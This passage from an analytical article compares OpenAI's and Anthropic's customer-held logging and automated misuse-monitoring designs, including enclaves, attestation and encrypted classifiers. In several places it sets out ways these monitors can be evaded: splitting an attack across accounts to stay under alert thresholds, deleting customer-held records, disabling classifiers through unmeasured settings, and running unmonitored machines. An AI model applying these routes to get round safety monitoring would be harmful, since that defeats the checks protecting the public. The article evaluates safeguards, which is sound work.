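| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | flagged text and a sample of requests | nobody, unless the law requires it |
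| Safety Retention | with OpenAI | text that classifiers flag | human reviewers |

Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception to the first three rows, because OpenAI's staff review them.

Suppose the law firm chooses zero retention with Private Safety Processing. Its prompts and answers stay in storage that the firm sets up and controls, and OpenAI's programs look for patterns across them. If the programs find one, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the firm thinks the alert is wrong, it can look up the exchanges in its own records and choose whether to show them to OpenAI.

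Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, covers customers for whom OpenAI has made a model ineligible for zero retention. OpenAI stores the encrypted logs. For the Decisions API, which this mode covers, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, under the same policy as its main interface.

OpenAI's documentation does not give the sample size, which determines which schemes can be detected from the record. If OpenAI kept one unflagged request in 20, chosen at random, an attacker who sent 300 variations of a forbidden prompt would leave about 15 in the record, enough to show a pattern. An attacker who asked five harmless-looking questions would have about a 2% chance of leaving two or more in the record.

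Private Retention also changes what a court could obtain. With zero retention, OpenAI had nothing to preserve when the *New York Times* wanted chat logs. With Private Retention, OpenAI holds a record, and its ban on human review has an exception for legal requirements. How much a court could learn would depend on who holds the encryption keys. In August OpenAI said that customers would control the keys for text on its infrastructure and that its staff would have no copy. OpenAI promises encryption in its Private Retention documentation but does not say there who holds the keys.

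A customer can control a key and still let the provider's software use it. OpenAI's setup instructions for the key-management product described earlier require customers to let OpenAI request encryption and decryption through their cloud account. Private Safety Processing may work differently, but any program that scans encrypted text for patterns must have access to the plaintext somewhere.

Under Safety Retention, people can read text. OpenAI may impose it on a customer with zero retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep and review whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation.

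### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including a security group with members from the largest US banks. Records of prompts and answers can be stored in the customer's existing storage account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the customer's own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. The 30-day retention requirement still applies, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, but the customer holds the data.

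Automated systems then examine a rolling window of this traffic, in which new records replace old ones. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, and Anthropic says its employees do not need to review them. A law firm can therefore have one of its lawyers look at a flagged letter without showing privileged material to an outsider.

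Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A firm that left automated review off would presumably stay under Anthropic's ordinary rules, which let approved reviewers read flagged text. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud company will bill for storing and moving the records.

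Anthropic aimed to make the system broadly available "later this fall" but does not appear to have announced broad availability by early December. Businesses apply through a form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, and submitting it does not guarantee access. On a page that covers Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic still says the system will arrive in phases beginning in the fall.

Until the new system arrives, Anthropic has no stored text to search for patterns from the businesses it has exempted from the 30-day rule. Some of the customers whose objections led to the system therefore get less monitoring than the rule provided.

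### A stolen key

Customer-held records are most useful when someone steals a customer's key. Suppose the law firm normally sends 300 requests a day, nearly all about letters and contracts, and one night a thief uses its key to send 2,000 about breaking into company networks. Under either new design, the scanning program could compare the thief's requests with weeks of the firm's normal requests, which a provider that stores no text can't do.

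The firm also has a good reason to act on the alert, and is better placed than a reviewer at the provider to ask its staff whether anyone sent those requests. Anthropic names stolen credentials as a target. OpenAI gives different examples, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, but the same comparison should work.

Both designs depend on somebody at the firm reading the alert. A bank probably has staff watching for alerts at night, but a ten-person law firm may not see one until Monday morning. OpenAI would receive the severity and could suspend the key itself. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it also receives a signal.

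### A customer who is the misuser

An alert is much less useful when it goes to the person causing the harm. If the law firm were a front for a fraud, Anthropic's flags would reach the people running it and might show them which requests had triggered them. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the flagged activity and could suspend the account, but the firm would hold the evidence and could refuse to share it.

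Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that under OpenAI's design, the vendor holds the alert and the customer holds the case. Gogia added that zero retention moves the work of investigation without removing it. That is a fair trade for an honest customer, who can investigate better than the provider, but a dishonest customer won't investigate.

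A dishonest customer could also delete or alter records in storage it controls. Neither company said in its announcement whether the scanning program would detect missing records.

Three things limit the damage. Both systems are open only to eligible businesses, so the provider can turn away a customer it knows little about. Real-time classifiers still block what they recognise. And a dishonest employee at an honest company is much easier to deal with than a dishonest company, because large companies already monitor their staff and want to catch such people.

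Vetting fails when a vetted customer passes on requests for someone else. The virology platform that Anthropic found this year hid its users behind a service with zero retention. Customer-held records would have exposed the platform only if that service had examined the flags and reported its own client.

### One scheme across several customers

Suppose the scanning program gives each request a suspicion score and sends an alert when any customer's total passes 10. A group splits an attack across three customer accounts, whose totals reach 4, 5 and 4. The combined score is 13, but no single total passes 10, so the program sends no alert.

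Both companies cite coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring. But each customer's records are stored separately, possibly under separate keys, and neither company explained in its announcement whether the program can compare records from different customers. Accounts belonging to the same customer should be easier to compare because they can share storage.

Providers can still link some accounts through payment details, internet addresses and the timing of requests. OpenAI could also compare the alerts it receives from different customers, but that would help only if each part of the scheme is suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

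This problem does not affect consumer accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the new system does not cover the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention. OpenAI can therefore still investigate a scam network that uses ordinary ChatGPT accounts, as it did in Cambodia.

### What the companies have left unclear

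The largest gap concerns the scanning program. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found it unclear how either company's software would read data the company said it could not see. The software might run on the customer's machines, on the provider's machines or in an enclave, and each would expose the text to different people. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described monitoring by "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean the customer runs them. One customer, evidently Wells Fargo, wrote that it keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

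The article came out before the technical white paper that OpenAI's documentation now cites for further detail. OpenAI does not state in the documentation itself how long customers must keep their records or how often its alerts are wrong.

The article also found that neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria by which it judges activity unsafe. Those criteria determine what the provider learns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic consulted the banks' group on when a person may look at the text, but Anthropic did not list those conditions in its announcement.

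Someone suing the provider might demand logs stored on a customer's servers, and neither company had addressed this in August. American courts can order a party to produce documents it controls even when somebody else holds them, so whether the provider must hand over the logs may depend on how freely its software can open the customer's store. The law firm's opponents could also ask the firm itself for its records. Under ordinary zero retention, the firm could have decided whether to keep any.

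### Classifiers inside enclaves

An enclave could run a safety classifier alongside the model. If the classifier flagged the lawyer's letter, the enclave could refuse the request or report the flag to the provider without sending the text. Attestation would cover the classifier along with the rest of the enclave's software.

Tetali, of OpenAI, argues that safety does not require broad access to user data, and that enclaves, encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The abstract of Tetali's talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

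Gloria Z, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives more detail in a post that does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. In the design MIRI published, the attested software must pass every input through safety classifiers. Flagged text goes to a second private system, which makes the moderation decision under its own attested rules. Users could prove they were old enough to use a service without revealing their identity. An outside auditor could request attestations from the provider's machines and confirm that the checks were present without reading anyone's prompts.

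How much a verdict reveals about a prompt depends on the classifier's categories. With eight categories and four levels of severity, a verdict has 32 possible values, far too few to reproduce the prompt's text. But a provider could add a category for prompts that mention a planned merger and then use the classifier to search for them. Users therefore need to know what the classifier flags. Publishing the whole classifier would let attackers test their prompts against it in private, so a provider would probably show it only to auditors, whom users would have to trust.

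The attestation must also cover the settings that switch the classifier on. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found that settings left out of the measurement were a major source of vulnerabilities. A single setting turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms. If the measurement didn't include such a setting, an enclave could run unmonitored and still pass the laptop's check.

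Even a complete measurement applies to only one machine. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second confidential virtual machine, without the monitoring, on the same hardware. Attestations from the monitored machines don't show that there are no unmonitored ones, so they can't assure a regulator that all use of a dangerous model passes through the safeguards. This doesn't affect the lawyer, who connects only to machines with the right measurement.

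An enclave that erases each prompt after answering can block requests but cannot link them to each other. To link them, it would have to keep an encrypted record between sessions, and users would also have to trust whoever controlled the key. If Apple's enclaves flagged a request, Apple could not tell which account to suspend, because its single-use credentials hide who sent the request. A provider could attach flags to accounts, but it would then know who had sent suspicious requests.

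Updating the classifier would be as slow as other repairs to an enclave, and the delay matters more once attackers have found a way past the classifier. A provider could save time by keeping the classifier's rules outside the measurement, but then nobody could check them.

The user would also have to trust more software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse-monitoring systems among the things that users of such services must still trust. A classifier that reads every prompt could contain flaws, which would add to the hardware weaknesses that affect any enclave.

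### Encrypted verdicts and local models

With homomorphic encryption, a server could run a classifier on a prompt it can't read, but the verdict would be encrypted too. Only the lawyer's laptop has the key, so the provider would have to rely on the laptop to decrypt the verdict and report it. Someone misusing the model could change the laptop's software to report that the prompt was harmless.

Speed is also a problem. At Cerium's speed on eight B200s, a classifier the size of BERT-Base would take about 70 seconds to read a 1,000-token letter in eight passes, before the far slower main model started.

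With a local model, only the owner can watch for misuse. A law firm that runs a model on its own machine can monitor how its staff use it, as it might monitor their email. If the firm chose not to, nobody outside it would see any misuse.

The table shows which of the seven monitoring functions from the previous section a provider keeps under each design. The Private Safety Processing column assumes the customer holds the records, and the enclave column assumes the enclave keeps none.

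| Function | Zero data retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Classifier in an enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if the user's device cooperates | no |
| Link requests | metadata only | within one customer | within one customer | metadata only | metadata only | no |
| Confirm or clear a flag | no stored text | the customer, who may share text | the customer's staff | a second private model, or the user | only if the user shares text | no |
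| Suspend an account and warn victims | suspend, seldom warn | suspend, but warnings depend on the customer | unclear, as flags go to the customer | suspend, if the verdict names an account | suspend, on metadata only | no |
| Notice stolen credentials | metadata only | probably | yes, a stated aim | metadata only | metadata only | no provider key to steal |
| Notice an agent overstepping | one step at a time | yes, a stated aim | probably | one request at a time | no | only the owner can |
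| Study how people use models | no | counts of alerts | unclear | counts of verdicts | no | no |

The two new designs preserve much more safety monitoring than the others because a program can still read the text. The entries marked "probably" are based on what the companies say they want to detect, since neither company has published test results.

### Monitoring that users can check

Privacy technology could make monitoring easier to trust. Customers of an ordinary service can't see what its monitoring programs look for, so a provider that said it was searching for bioweapons could secretly search for journalists' sources too. If the program ran in an enclave and its measurement appeared in a public log, the provider couldn't secretly add a new search.

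The same evidence could reassure people who worry about too little monitoring. Outsiders now have to take a provider's word that its classifiers are running. With attestation, an auditor could check that each machine serving a dangerous model had its safeguards on, and could catch a mistake like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms without waiting for the company to find it.

A less intrusive monitoring system may also catch more misuse than a thorough one, because fewer customers would refuse it. After Anthropic imposed its 30-day rule, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic later exempted some customers, so it could not look for patterns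 in their traffic.

This argument is strong, but it applies to systems that providers could build. In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers customers attestation of the scanning program. Customers who store their own records can be confident about where the text is, but they still have to trust what the provider says the program does with it.

### Investigations that need a reader

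Some decisions are hard to make when the provider sees only an alert's category and severity. In the earlier example, a detector flagged about 10,000 innocent accounts along with 95 attackers. A person who reads the text can often tell attackers from innocent customers. A provider that can't read it must suspend thousands of innocent customers, ignore most of its alerts or ask each flagged customer for an explanation.

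Asking customers to share flagged content works badly for those with the most to protect. If OpenAI's program flagged a law firm's settlement letter because it quotes a threat, the firm could clear itself by showing OpenAI the letter, but its professional duties might forbid that. A fraudster could also refuse, and OpenAI could not tell from the refusals alone which customer had a good reason.

The companies accept that human review helps. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that human review of flags "still adds value" by confirming misuse and clearing false alarms. Microsoft warns customers of its OpenAI service that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the text. Microsoft gives no figures, so the loss of accuracy could be small.

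Reviewers who read the content also find things that nobody had built a classifier to detect, such as the virology platform behind one blocked prompt, or signs that some of the Cambodian scammers were trafficking victims. A label such as "fraud, high" would have justified banning the accounts, but it would not have shown that some of the scammers might need help. It also would not have identified the scam's targets, whom the customer running the scam is unlikely to warn.

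At a bank or a law firm, the customer's own staff can do most of the reviewing instead of the provider's, and they know far more about what their colleagues were supposed to be doing. Anthropic's design therefore works well for honest organisations. If the organisation itself is misusing the model, someone outside it has to read the text, and customer-held records prevent that unless the customer agrees or a court intervenes.

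OpenAI has kept such a route in Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged text in the most serious cases. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, so a customer planning an attack could stop using the service before OpenAI stored any of their text.
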